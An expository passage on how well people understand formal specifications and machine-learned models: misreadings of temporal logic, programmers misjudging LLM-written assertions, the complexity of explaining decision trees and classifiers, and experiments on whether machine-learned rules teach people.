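Some of these errors may begin before validation, when people misunderstand the formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL, treats time as a sequence of separate states. Its operators include "always", "eventually", "next" (for the following state) and "until". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying how people misread LTL after a speaker at a research colloquium made a mistake while introducing it and nobody in the audience noticed.

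They gave three kinds of task to 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL and 11 students from a later year. The first row of this table counts only answers that showed an identifiable misconception, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether one sequence of states satisfies a formula | 12% wrong | 3% wrong | 14% wrong |
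| Put a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Put an English statement into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

One task was to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state". A common wrong answer was

eventually (red AND next (always not red))

The formula requires a moment when the light is on and after which it stays off. The light could flash fifty times first, because the last flash satisfies the formula. Two researchers who had worked in formal methods and 15 students missed this. They seem to have read "eventually" as "the first time that". Many people also thought that "red until green" would be true if red stayed on forever and green never came on, but in LTL green has to come on at some point.

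Students of Z, an older language for specifying software, made a similar kind of error. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students who had been learning Z for about two months. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about mathematical symbols and 79% of those about implications, which are statements of the form "if A, then B". They got 83% right for single implications, but 66% when one implication contained another.

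Their worst result, 63%, was for operations that the specification described incompletely. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think that the students read these like computer programs. In a program, a value stays the same unless the code changes it, but an incomplete Z operation allows any value it leaves out to become anything. Some of Greenman and colleagues' students likewise assumed that a light would not change unless the formula required it to. The corridor specification can be misread in the same way, since it permits whatever it doesn't forbid, including standing on the flag's square for the rest of the game.

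Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that modest training is enough for people to understand specifications. Their results support this for reading the symbols and following a single implication, but they asked people what a specification meant for particular inputs, not whether everything it allowed was acceptable. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is also encouraging about reading. People with no training in logic used a system called ASQ-IT to describe an agent's behaviour in a version of LTL, and they generally understood the results, though some struggled with the constraints. Their task, too, was limited to reading and writing queries.

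### The same bias among programmers

In July 2026, a larger experiment found a bias towards approval in a task that did not involve temporal logic. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions written by language models were correct. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a program's result is acceptable, so a reviewer might read it in place of the program. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with one assertion.

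The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way. More experienced programmers did no better.

One function takes two lists and returns the items they share, each listed once. Its incorrect assertion looked reasonable but was wrong when the first list contained a shared item twice. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the correct result is 1, but under the assertion it would be 1, 1. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

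These assertions ruled out some correct results, whereas an invalid robot specification allows some bad ones. Either way, the reader has to find one case among very many where the rule is wrong, which takes effort. Programmers who correctly rejected an assertion spent 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one spent 97. In a follow-up in which ten programmers thought aloud, those who decided that an assertion was wrong had usually worked through an example on which it failed.

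Plain-language comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall, which agrees with the finding that English text was no better than formulas for checking robots. Comments that left out one of an assertion's requirements made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment did. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (Halili, Spoletini and Grubb, 2025), students in a classroom interpreted LTL formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model. For validation, though, a translation can at best reproduce the formula's meaning, and the reader still has to work out what the formula permits.

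### Could training or software close the gap?

Defenders of formal specifications can object that nearly all the participants were new to the task and had only a short introduction to it. Siu and colleagues accept this, and don't claim to have measured how engineers would perform at work. Real reviewers would know the system, have some idea of how often its specifications were faulty, and face worse consequences for a mistake than the participants, who lost 67 cents. But real specifications are much longer. Siu told MIT News (2023) that even people who work on formal methods aren't really trained to check specifications in this way.

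The experiments do not show what a few months of the right practice would achieve. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose jobs involve finding cases that obey the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. One of their participants took this approach unaided, and it is a good way to counter the habit of looking for a plan that works: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

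The more serious objection is that experts normally check formulas with model checkers, programs that can prove whether a system can ever break a given rule, rather than by eye. In the corridor, a computer could list all 13 permitted paths and find the 12 losing ones instantly. But it could identify the losing paths only if somebody had given it the rule that the robot must bring the flag home, and an engineer who remembered that rule would probably have put it in the specification. Siu and Hurley's teams used a game with exact winning conditions so that every question had a right answer. They meant those conditions to stand for goals that are hard to write as formulas, such as watching out for cyclists. Greenman and colleagues add that if a system and its formula contain the same mistake, the checker will find no conflict between them.

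Software can also show examples to help people whose goals exist only in their heads. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which writes dangerous traffic situations as STL formulas, describes a tool for this called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, looks at behaviours that satisfy it, and revises the formula if it doesn't match what they meant. The researchers, who had backgrounds in logic, found the tool useful for their own formulas, but they did not compare people's accuracy with and without it.

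This lets the reader judge behaviours one at a time instead of all at once. Greenman and colleagues' participants made the fewest errors when they were given a single sequence, and judging whether a robot has brought the flag home doesn't require knowing the logic. In the corridor, a single permitted path chosen at random would reveal the mistake 12 times out of 13. But if only one permitted path in 1,000 were bad, someone who looked at 100 random paths would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

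The software therefore has to choose its examples well. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people paths that only just satisfy the specification. *Video2STL* (2026) explains that STL can score each path by the margin by which it satisfies a formula, which makes it possible to find such paths. When statements are joined by "and", the score is the lowest of their margins, and when they are joined by "or", it is the highest. Similarly, "always" takes the lowest margin across the time steps, and "eventually" takes the highest.

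In the corridor, however, every permitted path gets the same score. Each goes exactly as far as the flag, which is as close to red as the rules allow, so every margin is zero. The score measures how close a path comes to breaking the written rules, and the engineer's mistake was to leave a rule out. Close calls would be more useful for finding a badly chosen number, such as a safe distance that is too short. To find a missing rule, the software needs to show people permitted paths that differ in ways that matter to them, which it can't do without some information about what they want.

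## Questions that are hard to answer even for readable models

A computer can instantly check the loan rule against all 16 kinds of applicant, so it can catch a case that a reader would miss. But some questions about larger models are hard for computers too, even when the model is a decision tree that anyone could read. Some computer scientists consider one kind of model less interpretable than another if explanations of its decisions are harder to compute.

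### Tests that make no difference

An applicant who lacks only a credit history goes through four tests in the loan tree, but her guarantor and collateral are enough for approval, whatever the other two answers are.

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. All four of her answers together are a sufficient reason, though not a very informative one. A sufficient reason is irreducible if it stops being sufficient when any value is left out. "Guarantor and collateral" is irreducible because the lender refuses some people who have only one of them.

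An irreducible reason isn't always the smallest one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has savings, or who has both an income and a credit history. For an applicant with all three, "savings" is an irreducible reason, and so is "income and credit history".

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses the same function as the loan rule to show how much longer a path can be than a sufficient reason. With ten pairs of conditions, tested in order, an applicant who meets only the first condition in each of the first nine pairs and both conditions in the last goes through 20 tests. Meeting the last two conditions is enough to determine the decision. Even in the original loan tree, 5 of the 7 paths include an unnecessary test, and half of the 16 kinds of applicant follow one of those paths.

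Choosing a better tree doesn't always help. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, considered a function that, in the lender example, approves anyone who meets at least one of m conditions. A tree for this function must test all m conditions before it can refuse anyone, whatever order it tests them in. An applicant who meets only the last condition tested therefore goes through m tests, although that one condition is enough for approval.

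To see how common this is in practice, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public data sets with two programs. Interpretable AI, which is designed to produce readable trees, was limited to six tests per path. Incremental Tree Induction often produced much deeper trees.

| | Interpretable AI | Incremental Tree Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with an unnecessary test, on average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
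| Possible inputs that follow such a path, on average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Possible inputs that follow such a path, worst data set | 89% | 98% |

"Possible inputs" here means every combination of values, including many that may never occur, so the share of real cases could be higher or lower.

Trees designed to be as small as possible also had paths with unnecessary tests. In 2022, Izza and colleagues examined a published tree that predicts the result of a game of noughts and crosses. One of its paths tests five squares, although the two right-hand corners are enough to determine the prediction. They also listed 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, each with at least one path that had an unnecessary test. One path in a very deep tree for thyroid data had 40 tests when five inputs were enough, though some of those tests may have checked the same input more than once.

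Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. That definition is questionable, since people in the experiments on plausibility did not generally prefer shorter rules. But besides making an explanation longer, unnecessary tests can make a reader think that the applicant needed her income, or that she would have to report losing it.

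A path can also leave out a reason that matters. An applicant who meets all four conditions goes through only two tests, for income and credit history. Her path doesn't show that her guarantor and collateral would have been enough on their own, which she might want to know if she were about to lose her job.

A program can remove unnecessary tests quickly. It goes through the facts on a path and drops each one if the rest still rule out every path to the opposite outcome. In the loan tree, each of the four paths to refusal requires either no guarantor or no collateral, so having both rules out all four. For trees from Interpretable AI, this averaged 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training. The result is always irreducible, but it depends on the order in which the program drops facts and may not be the smallest sufficient reason, which is much harder to find.

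### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies questions by how fast the number of steps needed to answer them grows, in the worst case, with the size of the input. A question is in the class P if some method always answers it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Trying every combination of yes-or-no conditions takes too many steps to meet this standard, because each new condition doubles the number of combinations.

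Harder questions fall into several other classes:

- A question is in NP if a "yes" is easy to check once someone supplies the right evidence. For example, "Could this applicant get a loan by changing at most three things?" is in NP because anyone can try the three changes.
- A question is in coNP if a "no" is easy to check in the same way. "Do these two facts guarantee approval?" is in coNP because a single refused applicant with both facts shows that they don't.
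- The class Σ₂ᵖ includes questions such as "Do any five facts about this applicant guarantee approval?" Someone who is given the five facts may still face a hard coNP question to check them.
- The class #P consists of counting questions, such as how many kinds of applicant the lender approves.

A question is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. A fast method for any NP-complete question would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete questions are harder still. The comparisons below depend on these beliefs.

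### Three questions about three kinds of model

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. They call one kind of model more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first kind.

They studied linear classifiers (which output yes if a weighted sum reaches a threshold), multilayer neural networks, and decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that its branches can rejoin. The loan tree has two copies of the tests for guarantor and collateral, but a diagram can send every applicant who needs those tests to a single copy. The diagram therefore needs 4 tests instead of 6, and for ten pairs of conditions, 20 instead of 2,046. Every tree that never repeats a test on a path is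 also one of these diagrams.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason for this output? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If we know only some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

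The second result for diagrams also holds for ordinary decision trees. Networks are never in an easier class than the other models, which supports their reputation for being hard to interpret. But trees and linear classifiers have no overall ranking, because trees are easier for counting and linear classifiers are easier for finding smallest sufficient reasons.

These classes don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer classification for the first question. They showed that the question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the precision of the weights is limited and a further unproven assumption holds.

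### Why the ranking depends on the question

A program can find the fewest changes that would get an applicant approved by starting at the bottom of the diagram and working up. For example, an applicant who has only an income is one change from approval at the collateral test. At the guarantor test she is two changes away, because she would need both a guarantor and collateral. At the credit history test, she could gain a credit history, which is one change, or continue to the guarantor test, which would take two, so the smallest number is one. She already passes the income test, so the answer for the whole diagram is also one. The program needs only a small calculation at each test.

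Counting works similarly. Suppose we know only that an applicant has an income. There are 8 ways to fill in the other three answers. If she has a credit history, the lender approves her whatever the other two answers are, which covers 4 of the 8. If she doesn't, the lender approves her only if she has both a guarantor and collateral, which adds 1, for a total of 5. If each unknown answer were equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, her chance of approval would be 5 in 8, or 62.5%.

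We can add 4 and 1 because each applicant follows only one branch of the tree. The terms of a formula, however, can overlap. With income known, "credit history" covers 4 cases and "guarantor and collateral" covers 2, but the case with all three is in both groups, so the total is 5 rather than 6. One overlap is easy to subtract, but in a formula with many terms the overlaps can overlap too, and counting the cases a formula covers is #P-complete in general. A tree avoids this problem by separating the cases in advance, which is also why it can be much longer than the formula.

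For linear classifiers, sorting makes it easy to find the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision. Suppose another lender gives 4 points for income, 3 for a credit history, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for collateral, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant has everything except a guarantor, for a total of 8. We add her facts from most points to fewest until the total reaches 6, assuming she gets no points for anything else. Income gives 4, and credit history brings the total to 7, so those two facts are enough. Sorting works because if the two largest contributions hadn't reached 6, no other pair could have.

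Sorting doesn't work for trees because how much a fact adds depends on the other facts in the set. The set must rule out every path to the opposite outcome, and two facts may rule out some of the same paths. A program can quickly check whether a given set does this, but it may have to consider an enormous number of sets to find the smallest. For a neural network, even checking one set is coNP-complete.

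Counting is hard for linear classifiers because many different combinations of weights can reach the threshold. The problem is like counting the ways to pack a suitcase without exceeding a weight limit. However, Barceló and colleagues show that counting is manageable if the weights are small whole numbers. With 30 conditions worth 0 to 10 points each, there are only 301 possible totals. A program can add the conditions one at a time and record how many combinations give each total, which takes about 9,000 entries instead of more than a billion combinations. For other weights, a program can quickly find a close approximation of the count. Under the usual assumptions, neither shortcut is available for neural networks, so counting is easier in practice for linear classifiers, even though the table lists both as #P-complete.

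### Explaining one decision and explaining the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that whether a single decision is easier to explain than a whole model depends on the kind of model. For the whole model, they looked for the smallest set of inputs that always determines the output, whatever values the other inputs take.

| Kind of model | Smallest sufficient reason for one decision | Smallest set of inputs that determines every decision |
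|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram or tree | NP-complete | P |
| Linear classifier | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

One decision can have a huge number of irreducible reasons. If a lender approves anyone who meets at least 15 of 30 conditions, an applicant who meets all 30 has 155,117,520 irreducible reasons, because any 15 of the conditions are enough for approval. But Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one irreducible set of inputs that determines every decision. That set contains exactly the inputs that make a difference to at least one person's decision, so a program can find it by checking the inputs one at a time, in any order.

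For a tree, each of these checks is quick. The program compares every approving leaf with every refusing leaf and checks that they require incompatible values for at least one input in the set. The loan tree has 3 approving leaves and 4 refusing ones, so this takes 12 comparisons.

It can be hard to tell whether an input to a linear classifier ever affects the result. Suppose a lender requires at least 12 points, and income, credit history and a guarantor are worth 6 points each, while collateral is worth 1. Collateral never affects the decision, even though its positive weight suggests that it helps. The other three conditions can total only 0, 6, 12 or 18, and adding 1 never raises a total from below 12 to 12 or more. With many different weights, finding out whether some combination totals just below the threshold is a version of subset sum, a hard arithmetic problem.

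This matters for checks on discrimination. Bassan and colleagues give gender and age as examples of inputs that a decision may be required to ignore. In a linear classifier, an input with a weight of zero has no effect on the decision, but an input with a non-zero weight may also have no effect.

The result for trees doesn't mean that they are easy to understand as a whole. For the loan rule, the set that determines every decision consists of all four conditions. Someone told only this would not know that the conditions come in pairs. Bassan and colleagues measure how hard it is to find out which inputs matter, but a reader would want to know much more than that about the whole model.

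### Rule lists, approximations and regulation

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) extends these comparisons to sets and lists of rules, which are also readable models. It shows that for these models it is hard to find a small set of inputs that could change the output, even if one limits the search to very small sets. Trying every set of two inputs out of 100 takes 4,950 attempts, and every set of five takes over 75 million. The result suggests that no method can avoid this kind of growth for every model.

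In the loan formula with many terms, an applicant can turn a refusal into an approval by completing just one term. Applicants are more likely to ask how to do this than the reverse, and a program can answer easily by checking each term and choosing the one that needs the fewest changes. Turning an approval into a refusal requires changes that break every term at once. If the terms share conditions, finding the fewest changes that do this can be very hard.

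Accepting less exact answers might avoid this difficulty. Anchor, an explanation method that Hase and Bansal tested, looks for a condition that makes the output very likely instead of certain. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding the smallest such condition is also hard for neural networks and for models that combine many trees. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) found that explanations based on changing the input are often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate. They discuss what this means for policymakers who want to regulate explanations. If a law required every lender to report the smallest change that would have led to approval, compliance could be impossible for some large models. Requiring lenders to report any one change that would have led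 to approval would be much less demanding.

### Does computational difficulty measure human understanding?

Computational difficulty limits what people can do. People working by hand also follow methods, so if no fast method finds the smallest sufficient reason in every tree, training can't give them one. But this limit applies only to methods that have to work on every model of a given kind, however large, and someone trying to understand a model usually has just one to deal with.

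The worst cases may also be rare. In 2022, Izza and colleagues reported the sizes of the smallest and largest irreducible reasons on each of 18 long paths from trees for six data sets. On 14 of the paths, the largest had at most one more fact than the smallest. On those paths, a program that quickly found any irreducible reason would therefore have done almost as well as one that searched for the smallest. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation.

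These results don't apply to small models, because the complexity classes describe what happens as models grow. There are only 16 possible sets of facts about an applicant for the original loan, so anyone can find the smallest sufficient reason by trying them all. A small neural network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible combinations, which a computer can go through in moments, but a network that takes in photographs has far too many to try.

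Software can answer a question for the reader if the question is hard but not hopeless. Bassan and colleagues point out that existing programs for verifying neural networks could find the inputs that determine every decision by running about one check per input, though any check might be slow. A loan officer who learned from such a program that age never affects a decision would know something important about the network, but she still might not be able to predict any of its decisions.

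The opposite inference, from easy computation to easy understanding, is much weaker. A program can sort the weights of a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs almost instantly, but few people will learn much from a smallest sufficient reason that contains 400 facts. Counting is in P for trees, but a clerk who spent ten seconds on each test in the 41-page tree would need more than five and a half hours. People also approved faulty robot specifications, some of which were short enough for a computer to check immediately.

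Barceló and colleagues say that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they describe their work as comparing a formal notion of interpretability with common beliefs about a subjective one. They also acknowledge that their ranking of models depends on the choice of questions. Bassan and colleagues go further and say that their framework makes it possible to "formally measure interpretability".

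A complexity class also doesn't reflect structure that a reader may notice in a particular model. For example, the lender with ten pairs of conditions approves about 94% of all possible applicants. Each pair is incomplete for three quarters of them, and the pairs are independent because no two share a condition, so the share with no complete pair is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. Counting is #P-complete for formulas in general, but a clerk who has noticed the pairs can do this calculation on a pocket calculator.

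## Whether people learn something usable from a model

A clerk who notices that the loan conditions come in pairs has learned something she can use without looking at the formula. Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires that people learn from a model in this way, and researchers have tested whether they do with several machine learning systems. People learned a good deal from some machine-learned rules and nothing measurable from others, and in one experiment they did worse after studying an explanation.

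### Measuring the explanatory effect

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, knew of no documented attempt to apply Michie's criterion in the thirty years since he proposed it. They tested it by comparing people who had studied a machine's rules with people who had studied only the examples it learned from. Ai's team later called the difference between the two groups' average scores on new questions the explanatory effect:

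explanatory effect = mean score with the explanation − mean score with the examples alone

If trainee loan officers get 70% of new cases right after studying the lender's formula, and others get 55% right after studying only past decisions, the effect is 15 percentage points. A system is ultra-strong only if the effect is positive and too large to be put down to chance. A negative effect means the explanation did harm, because people would have done better with the examples alone.

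A simulation score measures how well people predict a model's output, whereas a score for what they learned from the model measures how well they do the task. The two scores are the same if the model is always right.

Under Muggleton and colleagues' definition, people study the rules briefly and then answer "without further sight" of them. If they could still see the rules, the test would measure whether they can look up and apply a rule, which they might do without learning anything.

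### A family tree disguised as chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues had a program learn the concept "grandparent" through inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples and background facts. Defining "grandparent" using only "father" and "mother" takes four rules, because X can be the father or the mother of someone who is the father or the mother of Y. The researchers presented the same network of relations as made-up chemistry so that nobody would recognise it.

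The researchers recruited 43 cognitive science students who knew logic and Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 22 students saw examples, tried to write down the rule and took a seven-question test. They then saw the rules that a program called Metagol had learned, and took a similar test. The other 21 first did an unrelated task, so that both groups would spend about the same time and effort, and then saw Metagol's rules and took the second test.

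Thirteen of the 22 students tried to write down the rule, and only one got it right. The researchers excluded that student, who had full marks on both tests, from the averages.

| What students had to go on | Students | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 21 | 1.76 |
| Examples first, then Metagol's rules | 21 | 5.24 |
| Metagol's rules straight away | 21 | 4.33 |

Practice may explain part of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, because these students took two tests. Students who saw the rules straight away had no such practice and still scored 2.57 points more than those with only examples. Including the excluded student would raise the examples-only average to about 2.0 and reduce this difference to 2.33, which is still large.

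The score of 1.76 is suspiciously low, though, because five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held between two given things, and someone who tossed a coin would average 2.5 on those alone. Many students probably said they didn't know, as some did in a companion experiment. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a greater willingness to answer. But 4.33 is well above 2.5, so the rules must have helped some students answer correctly.

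Muggleton and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. They conclude that some concepts are hard for people to find in examples but easy to apply once someone states them. "Grandparent" suited this test because the finished rule was short and almost nobody found it unaided, which left more room for an effect.

### Names for invented concepts

Programs of this kind can also invent intermediate concepts. Defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules if the program has only "father" and "mother". If it first defines a relation that covers both, it needs three rules, two for the new relation and one for "great-grandparent". People would call the new relation "parent", but the program cannot supply that name and uses a label such as p1 instead.

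In the companion experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether invented concepts and familiar names helped people understand programs. They analysed the answers of 78 students, who worked through programs for four family relations. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", and others saw q1 and q2. Each student had two programs that used the invented concept p1 and two that did not. For each program, students answered seven questions and tried to name the relation it described.

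Familiar names made the programs easier to understand. The invented concept, p1, did not help in general. It came closest to helping with "great-grandparent", where it saved the most reading, but only for students who had the meaningless names and had not yet tried to name the relation. These students scored about 1.6 points higher with p1 than without it, but this could have been chance (p = 0.09). Separately defined concepts had slowed people down in the experiment with alien recommendations, so the benefit of a shorter program may depend on whether readers can tell what its new terms mean.

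Students who found the right name for a relation also answered more questions correctly.

| Relation | Mean score, right name | Mean score, wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) |

"Ancestor" was the hardest, although its program is short. The program defines an ancestor as a parent, or as a parent of an ancestor, so the reader has to apply the definition to itself. Typical wrong names for it were too general, such as "related", while wrong names for "grandparent" were often too specific, such as "grandfather".

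These scores don't show that finding a name causes understanding. Students told to name the relation before answering did no better than students who named it afterwards. Muggleton and colleagues accept that working out the answers may instead have helped people recognise the relation. They suggest that a system could show more examples of a concept when a user can't quickly name it. The programs stayed on the screen while students answered, so the experiment measured how well students could use the rules in front of them, not what they remembered.

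### An explanation that made people worse

Ai's team tested whether machine-learned rules could teach people to win a game. In three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had no consistent effect. The adults already knew how to play, and the researchers thought the information had overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. The nine squares become nine territories on three islands, each marked with one or more resources. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. Each way to win corresponds to a line in the original game but no longer looks like one.

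A program called MIPlain learned how the first player can win. Its rules rely on the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Once your opponent has blocked it, you must be able to win in two.

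The researchers taught all the participants what a pair was. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then faced the original 15 again, rotated or reflected. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right. Half also saw words and pictures explaining why one move worked and the other failed, based on MIPlain's rules.

Of 90 people recruited online, the researchers analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average, with 29 in each group. For wins in one move, the explanations made no significant difference. For wins in two moves, people with explanations ended up doing better than people without them (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, the groups started level, but the people with explanations got worse after training (p = 0.005). A trial with university students had only nine people in the analysis, two of them without explanations, which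 is too few to confirm either result.

Some participants also had to describe the strategy behind their moves, but good descriptions were rare. For wins in two moves, online participants who had seen explanations gave 2 good descriptions out of 37, and those who had not gave 1 out of 33. These figures probably understate what people knew, because the researchers preferred to ask about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over. Still, the explanations seem to have improved people's play much more than their ability to state the rule.

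### The two limits of the cognitive window

Ai's team explain these results with a "cognitive window". They propose that a rule can help people only if it is small enough to learn and carrying it out is easier than solving the problem without it.

The limit on size comes from the number of rule sets that a learner might have to consider. Suppose that there are m templates for a rule, p concepts to put into them and at most j conditions in each rule. A rule has one conclusion and up to j conditions, which makes 1 + j places to fill, so there are at most m × p¹⁺ʲ possible rules. For a set of n rules, the number is

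(m × p¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ

MIPlain had four templates with at most two conditions each. The calculation includes two concepts, making a move and counting pairs, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules. There are 1,024 possible sets of two rules, about a million sets of four and about 34 billion sets of seven. Ai's team conjecture that an explanation does harm if its set of rules comes from a space too large for people to search.

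They counted how many of the relevant concepts people mentioned when describing their strategies, and from this estimated the limit at two rules for the online participants and four for the students. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules to write out in full, so it exceeds both limits.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers estimated the limits from descriptions of the three-move strategy and then used them to explain why that same strategy had been harmful. A better test would estimate the limit in one game and use it to predict the harm in another. It is also unclear why the number of possible rules should matter so much to someone who has just been told the right one.

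The other limit concerns the cost of carrying out a rule. Ai's team add up the symbols that a program handles as it runs. An unknown costs 1, a constant costs 1 for each character, and a statement costs 1 for its name plus the cost of everything in it. A noughts-and-crosses board has a name and nine squares, so it costs 10. Finding one legal move costs 34:

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
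| Ask which board can follow this one | name 1 + board 10 + unknown 1 | 12 |
| Find such a board | name 1 + old board 10 + new board 10 | 21 |
| Report success | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 + 21 + 1 | 34 |

According to the conjecture, an explanation can help only if its rule takes less work to carry out than a basic solution, one that uses as few concepts as possible. For a win in one move, the rule and the basic solution both try a move and check for a complete line, so the explanation saves no work. For a win in two, MIPlain's rule takes less work because it only has to count pairs, while the basic solution has to consider the opponent's possible replies. This was the only rule that helped.

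But 30 of the 34 points come from writing out boards, which a person can just look at. The calculation also treats counting pairs as a single step, although a player may have to check all eight lines for both sides. The points therefore describe a computer program much better than a person, and nobody has shown that how hard people find a step is proportional to its points.

### Teaching the parts in order

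In a later experiment, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) compared the effect of an explanation with the effect of changing the order of teaching. The topic was merge sort, which puts items in order by merging rows that are already sorted. To merge two rows, one repeatedly compares the first item left in each and takes the smaller. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, one can merge neighbours into 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3, merge the first two rows into 2–4–5–6, then merge that with 1–3. This takes 9 comparisons, while comparing every number with every other would take 15.

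Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight and could compare two at a time on a balance. Half learned to merge before they practised sorting, and half did these in the opposite order. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on machine-learned rules and others did not. Nobody saw an explanation of sorting. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed data from 79 whose scores on a short reasoning test were close to average, which left about 20 in each of the four groups.

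The score depended on how closely a person's order matched the right one. For example, ordering six fruits as 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 earned 0.657 because only one fruit was badly out of place.

People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had expected no benefit for merging, because the machine's rule was already the simplest solution and couldn't save people any effort. With groups this small, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

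Ai and colleagues also matched the comparisons people made to known sorting methods. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts that resembled merge sort rose from 2.5% in training to 10% in the test. With explanations, it rose only from 0 to 2.5%. The share that resembled quicksort, another method that divides the problem into parts, rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in that group. They interpret these changes as people rediscovering and adapting efficient strategies. The explanations did not lead many people to copy the machine's method.

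### Explanations that language models rated highly

In the game and sorting experiments, the researchers wrote templates by hand to turn the machine's rules into explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step with language models. They wanted to teach people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault.

In the training task, exactly one gate in an electrical circuit is broken, and connecting extra power at a chosen point shows which part of the circuit contains it. If a test leaves a fraction p of the suspects on one side and the rest on the other, the information it gives is

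H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits. The best strategy is therefore to split the suspects as evenly as possible. Participants' scores depended on how much information their chosen test would give compared with the best available test.

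A logic program learned this strategy from examples. Two language models that specialise in code then described its rules, and a third model combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three language models, including two that had also written explanations, rated the results for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The researchers chose the final explanations from the top quarter. They rejected some highly rated explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit and so would have taught people the wrong strategy.

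The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 got no explanation, 62 got explanations from the language models, and 42 got short ones written by experts. Everyone trained on circuits, then answered five questions about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy helps with all three kinds of question.

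In the preregistered analysis, the type of explanation had no significant effect on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). But the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. A comparison of 40 people with 62 would miss an effect of a third of a standard deviation more than half the time.

The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, people with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than people with no explanations (p = 0.046). They also outscored people with the language models' explanations by nearly as much (p = 0.038), who did no better than people with no explanations.

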